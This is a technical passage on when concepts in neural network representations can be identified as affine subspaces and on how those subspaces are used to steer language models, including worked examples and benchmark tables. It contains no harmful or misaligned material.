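The data consist of one general dataset and several that a collector has filtered by concept, such as "dark red objects" and "small objects". If the filters use n atomic concepts between them and are varied enough, the data determine the value of each atomic concept for every input, up to the order of the concepts and the scale and origin of their values. Typically n + 1 filtered datasets suffice, or n + 2 datasets in all, regardless of the latent dimension d. Learning five concepts in a latent space of 1,000 dimensions takes about seven datasets, whereas interventions on single factors would take about a thousand.

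To state this formally, let a₁, …, aₙ be the atoms, and let filter e, for e = 1, …, m, use some of them. If filter e uses atom i with target value bₑᵢ, set

Mₑᵢ = 1/σ² and Bₑᵢ = bₑᵢ/σ².

Otherwise, set both entries to zero. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The function f is injective and differentiable.
2. The atoms are linearly independent, and each appears in at least one filter.
3. The collector's errors are normal with standard deviation σ.
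4. The matrix M has rank n, and some vector v satisfies vᵀM = 0 while vᵀB has no zero entry.
5. For any two atoms i and j, some filter uses i without j.

Now suppose that another model, with mixing function f̃ and atoms ãᵢ, satisfies the same assumptions and produces the same m + 1 datasets. Then there are a reordering π, non-zero numbers λᵢ and a shift w such that

ãᵀ_π(i) f̃⁻¹(x) = λᵢ(aᵢᵀf⁻¹(x) + aᵢᵀw)

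for every atom i and every input x. We don't need to know in advance which atoms each filter uses.

The fourth assumption requires at least n + 1 filters, because a matrix with n rows and rank n has no non-zero v with vᵀM = 0. With exactly n + 1 filters, the assumption holds with probability one if any n rows of M are linearly independent and the target values are drawn independently from continuous distributions.

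### Two atoms and four datasets

Take n = 2, with redness z₁ and size z₂ as the atoms and σ = 1. Besides the general collection, we have three filtered datasets:

| Dataset | Target redness | Target size | Row of M | Row of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark red objects | 2 | None | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Small objects | None | −1 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Fairly red, large objects | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

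The matrix M has rank 2. The vector v = (1, 1, −1) gives vᵀM = (0, 0) and vᵀB = (1, −2), which has no zero entry. Each atom also appears in a filter without the other, so both diversity conditions (the fourth and fifth assumptions) hold.

For any photograph, we can estimate how much more common it is in the general collection than in each filtered dataset. Under the Gaussian noise model, the logarithm of this ratio is a constant plus half the squared violation of the filter's equations. Subtracting the lowest value that any photograph attains removes the constant and leaves three scores:

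s₁ = (z₁ − 2)²/2

s₂ = (z₂ + 1)²/2

s₃ = [(z₁ − 1)² + (z₂ − 1)²]/2

Suppose a photograph has s₁ = 2, s₂ = 2 and s₃ = 0.5. Its redness must be 0 or 4 given s₁, and its size must be 1 or −3 given s₂. Of the four combinations, redness 0 and size 1 gives s₃ = 0.5, while the others give 4.5, 8.5 and 12.5. So we can find the photograph's redness and size without knowing f.

The vector v shows why this works. Because vᵀM = 0, the squares cancel in

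s₁ + s₂ − s₃ = −z₁ + 2z₂ + 1.5,

and the coefficients that remain are the entries of −vᵀB. If the third dataset also had a target redness of 2, the coefficient of z₁ would be zero, and s₃ would be the same for a redness of 0 and a redness of 4.

### How the proof works

In the example we knew M and B, but to prove the theorem we have to recover them from the data as well. The proof relies on the scores being the same whether we compute them from latent vectors or from photographs. This is because changing variables from z to x multiplies the densities of the general collection and a filtered dataset by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

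To find M, we count dimensions. The photographs with the lowest s₁ form a curved surface of dimension d − 1, because the filter fixes one atom. Those with the lowest s₃ form a surface of dimension d − 2, because that filter fixes two. Minimising s₁ + s₂ also fixes two atoms, so the filter for dark red and the filter for small objects use different atoms. Minimising s₁ + s₂ + s₃ still fixes only two, so the third filter uses both of those. Repeating this count for every set of filters determines M up to the order of the atoms.

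To find the target values, we fix all atoms but one. Among the photographs with the lowest s₂, size is constant, and both s₁ and s₃ depend only on redness. Where s₁ is lowest in this group, s₃ is 0.5 above its minimum for the group. That 0.5 is half the squared difference between the two redness target values, so they are 1 unit apart. Repeating the comparison gives all the differences between an atom's target values, up to one choice of sign.

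Any two models that fit the data now have the same M and B, up to conventions. Rajendran and colleagues compare the derivatives of the models' scores to show that both models must assign the same atomic values to almost every input and therefore, by continuity, to every input.

An earlier technique gives a simpler proof but needs 2n + 1 datasets. It requires the combined matrix [M, B] to have rank 2n, so that some combination of the scores isolates each atom as a linear term, but it allows the noise level to differ between datasets.

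### What the assumptions rule out

If f were not injective, a white object under red light might produce the same photograph as a red object under white light. No function of the photograph could then recover the object's redness. Differentiability prevents a model from cutting up the latent space and putting it back together differently. Without it, a model could, for example, replace redness by its distance from 2, which is not differentiable at 2.

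The atoms must be linearly independent because the proof uses them as coordinates. If one of three atoms were the sum of the other two, fixing all three would remove only two dimensions, and counting dimensions would give the wrong number of atoms. The filters must also share their atoms exactly. This is demanding for natural concepts, since "red" in "red car" and "red hair" would have to measure the same quantity.

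Normal errors make the scores quadratic. Rajendran and colleagues expect similar results for other known noise distributions. But if the shape of the noise were unknown, one filtered dataset could not determine the scale of redness. For example, if u is the distance from the target, replacing u with u + u³ distorts the scale, but a different symmetric error density could produce exactly the same weights.

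The rank condition ensures that the scores can be separated into individual atoms. Suppose four filters on four atoms set the pairs (z₁, z₂), (z₃, z₄), (z₁, z₃) and (z₂, z₄) to zero. No atom always occurs with another, but M has rank 3 rather than 4. Each score is half the sum of two squares, so adding a small amount to z₁² and z₄² while subtracting it from z₂² and z₃² leaves all four scores unchanged, and the data cannot determine the values.

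The condition on vᵀB is sufficient but not always necessary. If each filter used only one atom, the score (z₁ − 2)²/2 would leave only the sign of z₁ − 2 unknown. A differentiable model could only reverse this sign everywhere at once, which is the same as rescaling by −1, so n filtered datasets would be enough in this case. Rajendran and colleagues likewise expect that n + 1 datasets in all can suffice under suitable assumptions.

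The last assumption rules out atoms that always occur together. If every filter that used redness also used size, and vice versa, we could rotate the two atoms and their target values together without changing any score. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) recovers concepts without assuming they are linear, by comparing classes of data, but it still needs a diversity condition. Where that condition fails, recovery requires extra assumptions such as linearity.

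### Tests on synthetic data

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on data whose true atoms they knew. They drew latent vectors from a mixture of three normal distributions and passed them through either a linear map or a small neural network. For n atoms they used n + 1 filtered datasets of 5,000 examples each. They then trained their classifier with the quadratic last layer to tell each filtered dataset from the general one. This is *contrastive* training, which learns from comparisons between examples.

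The table gives averages over five runs. R² measures how well a linear function of the learned values predicts the true ones. The correlation pairs each learned value with one true atom, so it falls if the network blends atoms together.

| Atoms | Latent dimensions | Observed dimensions | Linear map: R² / correlation | Non-linear map: R² / correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
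| 3 | 4 | 6 | 0.99 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.87 |
| 4 | 15 | 18 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 0.84 |
| 4 | 20 | 22 | 0.94 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.84 |
| 4 | 25 | 28 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.72 |

In the three smaller settings, R² is between 0.94 and 0.99 and the correlation between 0.86 and 0.98. With three atoms and a linear map, the network found almost exactly the right row space but partly mixed the atoms within it. Results are worse with 25 latent dimensions, so learning evidently gets harder as d grows, even though the number of datasets the theorem requires does not. The data satisfied the noise model by construction, so the experiment tests the learning method and not whether real concepts have this form.

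### CLIP and the 3D-Shapes images

To test trained networks, Rajendran and colleagues used CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. A caption acts somewhat like a filter, because images captioned "a red flower" have been selected, with some noise, for the concepts "red" and "flower".

The researchers used 3D-Shapes, a collection of computer-generated scenes that each contain one object. The scenes vary in six known properties: 10 floor hues, 10 wall hues, 10 object hues, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 viewing angles. Two CLIP models, one based on a vision transformer and one on a residual network, turned every image into a vector z. For each property, the researchers used half of the images to train a logistic probe on every pair of values. They averaged the probes' weight vectors into a single vector a and computed aᵀz on the other half.

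If each shape satisfies an equation, aᵀz should be nearly constant across cubes of any colour, size or angle. For the vision transformer, the standard deviation of aᵀz was 1.4 for cubes, 1.6 for cylinders, 1.6 for balls and 3.1 for ellipsoids, while its averages for cubes and cylinders were more than 5 apart. If the four shapes are equally common, these figures imply a variance ratio of at most 0.15 for cubes, cylinders and balls, and at most 0.56 for ellipsoids. The same limits hold for the residual network. So most of the shapes lie much closer to a hyperplane than Gemma's categories of words did, although here the shapes are compared only with other simple rendered scenes.

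Rajendran and colleagues report that size and viewing angle also fitted well, but the value for angle reflected how large the angle was, not whether the view was from the left or the right. The three hues fitted less well, perhaps because a colour takes at least two numbers to describe.

The theorem also predicts that two models that fit the same data will assign linearly related values, with a correlation of 1 or −1. The two CLIP models' values were clearly but imperfectly correlated for most properties, at 0.95 for shape, 0.83 to 0.86 for the hues and −0.70 for angle, but the correlation for size was only 0.53. Rajendran and colleagues caution that CLIP's training objective does not directly match their framework, so the theorem does not explain these results.

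### What the theorem implies for language models

The theorem assumes that concepts are already linear in some latent space and shows when data determine their equations. It does not show that concepts are linear in the vectors of a trained network. A language model also learns from one large mixture of text, not from a general dataset and a set of noisy filters. When Rajendran and colleagues apply their framework to language models, they assume that diverse training data play a similar role, but they present this application as a heuristic.

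Another identifiability theorem applies more directly, because it uses the softmax formula itself. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, state it for two models with vectors of the same dimension that assign exactly the same probabilities to every next token. At least one of the models must be *diverse*, which means that its context vectors span the whole space and so do the differences between its unembedding vectors. Then the context vectors of the two models are related by an invertible matrix R:

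λ(x) = Rλ′(x).

An invertible change of coordinates relates the two models, so a concept's equations in one carry over to the other with the same constraint rank. Whether the equations exist therefore depends only on the model's predictions, not on how training arranged its vectors.

Without the diversity condition, a linear equation can hold in one model and fail in another that makes the same predictions. Suppose all unembedding vectors have the same third coordinate. The third coordinate of a context vector then adds the same amount to every token's score, so it has no effect on the probabilities. It could be constant for all French contexts in one model and vary arbitrarily in another. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. They show that models with the same predictions are linearly related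 only after projection onto the parts of their vectors that affect the probabilities. Under suitable conditions, a linear property of those parts holds either in all such models or in none.

In practice, two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and nearly identical predictions may not be enough to make their vectors linearly related. The usual training loss measures the difference between two distributions by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which gives little weight to very unlikely events. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small but whose vectors are far from linearly related. The models can give very unlikely tokens very different scores with little effect on the KL divergence.

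Nielsen and colleagues show that closeness in the scores themselves does guarantee nearly linear agreement. If every token has a probability of at least τ, the average squared distance between the two models' centred score vectors is at most

4(log τ)²/τ

times their KL divergence. For a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/256,000, so this factor is at least 159 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would then allow a squared distance of about 159,000. The bound says almost nothing for a realistic language model.

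They also trained small "student" networks to imitate a larger "teacher". Students trained to match the teacher's scores kept its linearly readable concepts much better than students trained to minimise the KL divergence. Two language models could therefore have similar losses while only one represents a concept by linear equations.

These results concern the final vectors. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to internal layers, where the guarantee depends on how much the remaining layers stretch or compress distances.

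*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) finds that the final vectors linearly encode the log-probabilities of the concepts behind a text. The result requires, among other conditions, optimal training and contexts that almost completely determine the concepts. Linear encoding alone does not put a concept's instances on a hyperplane, since two French sentences can have very different log-odds of being French.

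### Why training might produce linear structure

Identifiability theorems do not explain why a network should represent concepts linearly. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) study this question in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, using a simplified model of language. Each token corresponds to a list of yes/no concepts, such as female and royal. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves the others open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.

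Matching log-odds are one explanation. Suppose the odds of "queen" against "king" equal those of "woman" against "man" in every context that leaves gender open. Then γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") have the same inner product with the vector of every such context, so the two differences are equal within the space those vectors span.

Real text rarely has such regular odds, so Jiang and colleagues also examine gradient descent. Consider a context that fixes the gender as female and one that fixes it as male. To make "king" nearly impossible in the first and "queen" nearly impossible in the second, the difference γ("queen") − γ("king") needs a large positive inner product with the female context's vector and a large negative one with the male context's vector. The difference therefore acts as a linear classifier for the two contexts. Gradient descent on an exponential loss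 turns such a classifier towards the direction with the widest margin. The difference γ("woman") − γ("man") has to separate the same two contexts, so it turns towards the same direction.

The proof covers only this part of the training problem. Simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies gave the same result, with average cosines of at least 0.97 between differences for the same concept. In Llama 2, context differences between languages also aligned best with the matching word differences, but much less closely than in the simulations.

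*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) solves the training dynamics exactly for networks without non-linear functions. It also reports that removing non-linear functions from the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4 made linear probes generalise better.

Parallel differences give a common normal vector a, but they do not ensure that all female words have the same inner product with a. "Queen" and "woman" lie on the same hyperplane only if the difference between them, which reflects royalty, is orthogonal to a. Jiang and colleagues show that concepts unrelated in their model can have orthogonal directions if the directions of context vectors and unembedding vectors match.

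Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, derive both properties from two requirements on linear classifiers trained on only some of the 2ᵏ combinations of k yes/no concepts. The classifiers must recognise every concept in the unseen combinations, such as a person on a cat after training on a cat on a person. They must also assign the same probabilities whichever valid training set was used. With three concepts, a valid set could be any five of the eight combinations, or one combination plus the three that each differ from it in one concept.

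Under gradient descent with the usual loss, Uselis and colleagues prove that the vector of a combination c must be a sum with one term per concept,

z_c = u₁,c₁ + … + uₖ,cₖ,

and that the differences uᵢ,₁ − uᵢ,₀ for different concepts must be orthogonal. The converse also holds in this setting.

Under this structure, every concept lies on a hyperplane. For "red", let a be the difference uᵢ,₁ − uᵢ,₀. Switching any other concept on or off leaves aᵀz unchanged, because the resulting shift in z is orthogonal to a. All red inputs therefore share one value of aᵀz and all other inputs share another, as an exact affine readout requires. The proof derives this geometry by showing that every training example must lie exactly on the classifier's margin.

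The conclusion assumes that classifiers trained on different data give identical probabilities, but real classifiers give somewhat different ones. Uselis and colleagues measured how closely existing image models fit the predicted structure. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of one term per concept accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, after whitening and projection onto the directions that probes use, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Across three datasets, models that fitted the sum better also recognised unseen combinations of concepts more accurately.

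## Steering a model with affine subspaces

If we know a concept's equations, we can use them to edit vectors. For example, we can change a mammal's vector until it satisfies the bird equations. Many changes would do this, but some would also alter the animal's size or habitat, so a natural choice is the smallest change.

### The smallest change

Suppose we want to move a vector x into the subspace Ax = b′. The change δ must satisfy A(x + δ) = b′, or

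Aδ = b′ − Ax.

Any δ is the sum of a vector in the row space of A and a vector in its null space, and these two parts are orthogonal. The null-space part contributes nothing to Aδ but makes δ longer, so the shortest δ has no such part. It therefore has the form Aᵀu, and substituting this gives AAᵀu = b′ − Ax. If the rows of A are independent, AAᵀ is invertible, and the new vector is

x′ = x + Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(b′ − Ax) = x + A⁺(b′ − Ax).

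In the toy example, A has the rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0), so AAᵀ is twice the identity matrix and A⁺ = Aᵀ/2. The mammal x = (1, 1, 0.3, 0.7) has Ax = (2, 0), while birds have b′ = (2, 2). Multiplying the difference b′ − Ax = (0, 2) by A⁺ gives (1, −1, 0, 0), and adding this to x gives x′ = (2, 0, 0.3, 0.7). The last two coordinates, size and habitat, stay the same.

Many steering methods instead add the same vector to every activation. For an exact mammal, adding (1, −1, 0, 0) gives the same result as the formula, but for other starting points the results differ:

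| Starting vector | Smallest change to a bird | Adding (1, −1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mammal (1, 1, 0.3, 0.7) | (2, 0, 0.3, 0.7) | (2, 0, 0.3, 0.7) |
| Noisy mammal (1.1, 1, 0.3, 0.7) | (2, 0, 0.3, 0.7) | (2.1, 0, 0.3, 0.7) |
| Bird (2, 0, 0.3, 0.7) | No change | (3, −1, 0.3, 0.7) |
| Lamp (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1, 1) | (1.3, −0.7, 1, 1) |

Adding the fixed vector moves the bird past the bird subspace, and it gives the lamp the bird value of x₁ − x₂ without making the lamp an animal.

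Adding a fixed vector preserves the natural variation among instances, which the formula removes. Suppose we edit only the examples of one class, under the weaker requirement that their mean match the mean of a second class. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Representation Surgery* that, among all affine maps that achieve this, adding the difference between the two means changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance.

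Singh and colleagues also derive the best affine map that matches covariances as well as means. For a single quantity, this map shifts the mean and rescales the deviations from it. If x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.2 among mammals and 0.1 among birds, the map halves each mammal's deviation. Adding a fixed vector would leave the standard deviation at 0.2, and moving each mammal to the nearest point in the bird subspace would reduce it to zero.

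Another common method reflects a vector h across the hyperplane through the origin that is perpendicular to a steering vector s of length 1:

h − 2(sᵀh)s.

With s = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, this reflection leaves exact mammals where they are, because their value of x₁ − x₂ is 0, and turns a bird, with value 2, into a fish, with value −2. It fails to swap mammals and birds because it is centred on the origin. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that reflection is the least disruptive affine way to swap a concept with its complement if the vectors have mean zero and identity covariance. The paper's general solution centres and whitens the vectors first. If half of the animals are mammals and half are birds, the centre is at x₁ − x₂ = 1, and reflecting there exchanges the two classes. A further method, also called MidSteer, handles one-way changes and pairs of concepts that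 do not cover the whole dataset.

### Which change counts as smallest

The length of a change depends on the coordinates. If we measure it after whitening a collection with covariance Σ, the smallest change is

ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(b′ − Ax).

In the earlier example, redness had a standard deviation of 1, shape had a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation was 0.9. The smallest change that raises redness by 2 is (2, 0) if we measure size in the original coordinates, and it leaves shape unchanged. If we measure size in whitened coordinates, the smallest change is (2, 18) when converted back to the original coordinates, so it also raises shape by 18.

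Neither answer is always better. The first changes only the intended concept but produces an unusual object. If the shape was typical for the old redness, it is now about four standard deviations from typical for the new one. The second also changes the shape, which produces a more typical object. The class means in the earlier example also differed along this second direction.

### Moving activations to a target range

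With a single equation aᵀx = b′, the formula becomes

x′ = x + (b′ − aᵀx)a/‖a‖².

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) brings a linear probe's score into a chosen range. It leaves the activation unchanged if the score is already in the range, and otherwise moves it to the nearer of the two hyperplanes that bound the range. For example, to reduce a logistic probe's estimate of toxicity to 1 per cent, it lowers the probe's log-odds to log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6.

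The experiments used a probe trained for each layer and applied the method at every layer after the eighth in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They covered toxicity, sentiment and switching from English to Spanish. The probes' scores always ended up in the chosen range, as the mathematics guarantees.

The generated text followed the targets less exactly. Lower targets consistently reduced toxicity or negativity, but even the most extreme targets did not eliminate it. Steering between English and Spanish, however, covered the whole range from one language to the other. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that a property can be linearly readable in a model without being exactly controllable by linear methods.

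The method also depends on the probe working for new inputs. On text like the training data, a classifier's average probability that the steered output was Spanish was at least 0.91 for each of the three models. On prompts containing computer code, the average was 0.89 for Llama and 0.93 for Mistral but 0.29 for Gemma, which often switched to French or Portuguese. Learning to distinguish only English from Spanish does not require a probe to separate Spanish from other Romance languages, so moving away from English may have been enough for the probe to classify the result as Spanish.

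### Averaging the differences between true and false answers

We rarely know A in practice. Inference-Time Intervention, a technique for making language models more truthful, instead runs pairs of true and false answers to the same questions through the model and averages the differences between their activations. While the model generates text, the technique adds a multiple of this average to the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block.

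*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran et al.) uses its definition of a concept to explain why steering works. Suppose false answers satisfy Ah = b₀ and true answers satisfy Ah = b₁, where h contains the outputs of the attention heads. The ideal steering vector is A⁺(b₁ − b₀), because it changes the answer from false to true without moving h along the free directions. Each observed difference ηᵢ between a true and a false answer satisfies Aηᵢ = b₁ − b₀, but it also includes changes along the free directions, such as a change of topic.

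Those other changes cancel in the average if they vary independently from pair to pair and have a mean of zero. Suppose three mammal–bird pairs have the differences (1, −1, 2, −1), (1, −1, −3, 0) and (1, −1, 1, 1). Their average is (1, −1, 0, 0), which is exactly the steering vector in the toy example. For an atomic concept with the equation aᵀh = b, the average becomes parallel to the normal vector a.

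This differs from the earlier result that class means can differ along a direction far from the normal vector, because here each pair contains two answers to the same question that ideally differ only in truth. But if true answers are systematically longer or more cautious than false ones, averaging over more pairs will not remove that difference. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* describes the argument as heuristic and makes no formal claim about natural language.

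The framework also suggests why stronger steering towards truthfulness made the models less helpful. If truthfulness and helpfulness share an atom, changing the value of one will usually change the other.

### Steering matrices

Any weighted average of the differences ηᵢ has the same effect on the truth equations, because each ηᵢ satisfies Aηᵢ = b₁ − b₀. Rajendran and colleagues use this freedom to give more weight to training questions that resemble the current one. They measure resemblance by the inner product of vectors λ from a separate sentence-embedding model, so the steering vector for a question x is

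η(x) = ∑ᵢ (λ(x)ᵀλ(cᵢ)) ηᵢ = Mλ(x), where M = ∑ᵢ ηᵢλ(cᵢ)ᵀ

and cᵢ is the i-th training question. The *steering matrix* M does not depend on x, so the researchers can compute it in advance. They then normalise η(x), so the weights do not have to add up to 1, although a negative total would push the model towards falsehood.

η(x) makes the direction depend on the input's topic, but it does not measure how far the activation is from the "true" subspace. The minimal-change formula uses that distance to set the size of each activation's correction.

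The matrices were tested on LLaMA-7B, a first-generation model now mainly of historical interest. The multiple-choice questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions and similar sources of error. The language-modelling loss is the cross-entropy of next-token predictions on ordinary web text, and the KL divergence measures how much steering changed those predictions.

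| Method | Accuracy (%) | Language-modelling loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 25.7 | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8 | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Direction found without truth labels | 26.2 | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Probe's weight vector | 27.0 | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 28.8 | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Steering matrices | 29.5 | 2.61 | 0.41 |

The matrices raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points over the mean difference, or about six questions. They also raised the loss from 2.16 to 2.61, which means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token fell by about 36 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the mean difference. The methods that improved accuracy most also changed the model most, so the table does not show whether the matrices give a better direction or just a stronger intervention.

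The performance gap between steering with the probe's weight vector and steering with the mean difference is also hard to interpret. Under the Gaussian noise model, an ideal probe recovers the normal vector. If the mean difference had recovered it too, the two methods should have performed similarly at equal strength. But they were tested at different strengths, so the gap does not refute the explanation.

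### Sampling from a subspace: MAXBENCH

A concept such as "animal" includes many values, but a single steering vector tends to produce the same few. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, proposes sampling points from an affine subspace instead, and uses the resulting variety to measure how much of a concept the subspace covers.

In September 2026, Appapogu and colleagues tested this approach more widely in MAXBENCH, using six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) and four models (Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B).

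Five of the ten methods are the affine estimators described earlier. Two others each find a single direction. One subtracts the mean of non-examples from the mean of examples, and the other, ReFT-r1, trains a direction to detect the concept and steer towards it. The eighth method uses the most relevant features of a sparse autoencoder. The ninth divides the activations of general text into 9,000 normal distributions and picks the one that best matches the concept. The tenth fits a smooth curve, or *spline*, and applies only to ordered concepts.

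To sample from an affine subspace, Appapogu and colleagues draw random coordinates z from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and compute s = Lz + c, with free directions L and offset c. They choose σ so that as many samples as possible have lengths typical of the model's activations. They then blend the sample into the current activation h:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs.

A grid search sets the strength α, which then decays as the model generates text, so that the concept appears early without dominating the output.

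Because s satisfies the subspace's equations As = b, the blend satisfies

Ah′ − b = (1 − α)(Ah − b).

With α = 0.6, for instance, each equation's violation shrinks to 40 per cent of its original size. The blend also replaces part of what h encoded along the free directions, so it changes h more than this reduction requires. Because it moves h closer to satisfying all of the subspace's equations, including the many unrelated to animals, it can erase information about the user's request.

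The prompts come from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. Five test prompts with 30 samples each give 150 outputs. Another language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, scores each output from 0 to 2 on three measures. The *concept* score is 2 if the text refers to an instance of the concept in its intended sense, 1 if it uses a related word in another sense, such as "Jaguar" for a car, and 0 if the concept is absent. The *fluency* score measures whether the text reads naturally, and the *instruction* score whether it attempts the requested task.

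The *diversity* score, also between 0 and 2, covers all the outputs together. It is the sum of two normalised entropies, one over instances such as "lion" and one over categories such as "mammal". For concepts without categories, the score uses twice the instance entropy. The overall MAXBENCH score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, so a single low score reduces it sharply. For example, scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0.2 give 0.62.

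The table gives the average overall scores across concepts. The isotropic baseline samples in every direction around the mean of the concept's examples, without using any estimated free directions.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five affine estimators | 1.54–1.59 | 1.35–1.45 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.22–1.26 |
| Isotropic baseline | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
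| One direction (difference in means) | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| One direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Mixture of normal distributions | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The affine estimators beat both one-direction methods in every model, though in Llama the advantage over the difference in means is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.33 to 0.50. The comparison also favours the affine estimators because Appapogu and colleagues report the best result for each concept from up to five settings of the number of free directions, and the one-direction methods have no such setting.

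The sampling procedure puts the one-direction methods at a further disadvantage because their offset is zero and the random coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half of the samples point away from the concept. Simply adding the direction instead often produced outputs that mentioned only a few instances.

### The offset and the free directions

In Gemma-3-1B, the isotropic baseline scores within 0.2 points of the affine estimators even though it uses only the offset. Setting the offset to zero while keeping the estimated directions lowers the scores in all four models. Appapogu and colleagues conclude that most of the affine estimators' advantage comes from the offset, and suggest that a concept may be better described by a typical example than by a direction.

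In the other models, however, the isotropic baseline scores at most 0.63, well below every affine estimator, so the offset alone is not enough.

But a low isotropic score does not prove that the estimated directions carry the concept. In Llama and Qwen, the baseline's fluency scores are 0.64 and 0.27, so the noise seems to damage the text generally. A few random directions might do less damage than noise in every direction. Sampling along as many random directions as there are estimated ones, around the same offset, would test this. In Gemma-3-27B, damage to the text is a less likely explanation for the low concept score of 0.36, because fluency is 1.62.

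An offset of zero is also a weak baseline, because activations may be far from the origin whatever the text is about. A comparison with the mean activation on general text as the offset would show how much of the advantage is specific to the concept.

Steering with the estimated subspaces also makes models mention animals that were not in the fitting data. In Gemma-3-1B, factor analysis and pairwise mean differences each produced an average of 72 such mentions, compared with 41 for the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma-3-27B, however, the sparse autoencoder features produced 57, more than the 29 to 35 produced by the affine estimators.

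### Days of the week and prompting

The spline method computes an average activation for each day, projects the averages onto a few principal components, and fits a closed curve through them. It then samples from this curve instead of a flat subspace. The next table gives the overall scores for days in the three larger models.

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
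| Spline, all days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Spline, some days missing | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Five affine estimators | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

When given all seven days, the spline has the highest score in Gemma-3-27B but scores below every affine estimator in Llama. The affine estimators were given only some of the days. Under the same restriction, the spline ties with the best affine estimator in Gemma-3-27B and scores below all of them in the other two models. These scores therefore give no reason to prefer a curve to a flat subspace, although there is other evidence that days form a circle.

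Prompting means telling the model to make the concept central to its answer. Gemma-3-1B often fails to do this and has a concept score of 0.67, while the affine estimators score between 1.50 and 1.64. The three larger models follow the instruction almost perfectly, with concept scores of at least 1.95, and prompting has the highest overall score in each of them. Prompting is therefore the better choice when the only goal is to get a capable model to mention animals.

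### What successful steering establishes

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Steering tests whether changing that information affects the output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes an example from Othello-GPT, which predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used linear probes to find directions for the state of the board, and adding or subtracting these directions changed the model's predicted moves. This is strong evidence that the model uses the board information along those directions.

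However, successful steering does not uniquely determine the equations. If δ moves a vector onto the target subspace, so does δ + v for any v with Av = 0. Such a v may change the size or habitat of an animal without affecting whether the output mentions a bird. Very different vectors can therefore steer equally well, which may be one reason the five affine estimators have such similar scores.

Steering also cannot easily distinguish an equation, aᵀx = b, from a threshold, aᵀx > t. If a model writes about birds whenever aᵀx > t, setting aᵀx to any fixed value above t will make it write about birds, even though aᵀx varies across ordinary text about birds. Increasing aᵀx further could test for an upper limit, but large changes tend to make the text less fluent whether or not the concept has one.

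Samples from the isotropic baseline have probability zero of lying on any given lower-dimensional subspace, yet in Gemma-3-1B they scored almost as well as samples from the estimated subspaces. So the activations that make this model write about animals must extend well beyond the estimated subspaces.

A model can have a concept even if steering toward it scores poorly. In Gemma-3-27B, prompting had a concept score of 1.99, while the affine estimators scored between 1.18 and 1.34. The model can write about the six concepts when prompted, so the low steering scores may reflect the choice of layer, the strength of the intervention or a wrong assumption about the concepts' geometry.

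Measuring side effects would test the equations more specifically. One could make the smallest change from mammal to bird in a language model and check whether the model still gives the same answers about the animal's size and habitat. The instruction score in MAXBENCH measures side effects only roughly, since an output can score 2 even if its facts are wrong. Even so, the instruction score tended to fall as the concept score rose, so stronger steering often disturbed more than the intended concept.

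## Concepts that do not fit a flat subspace

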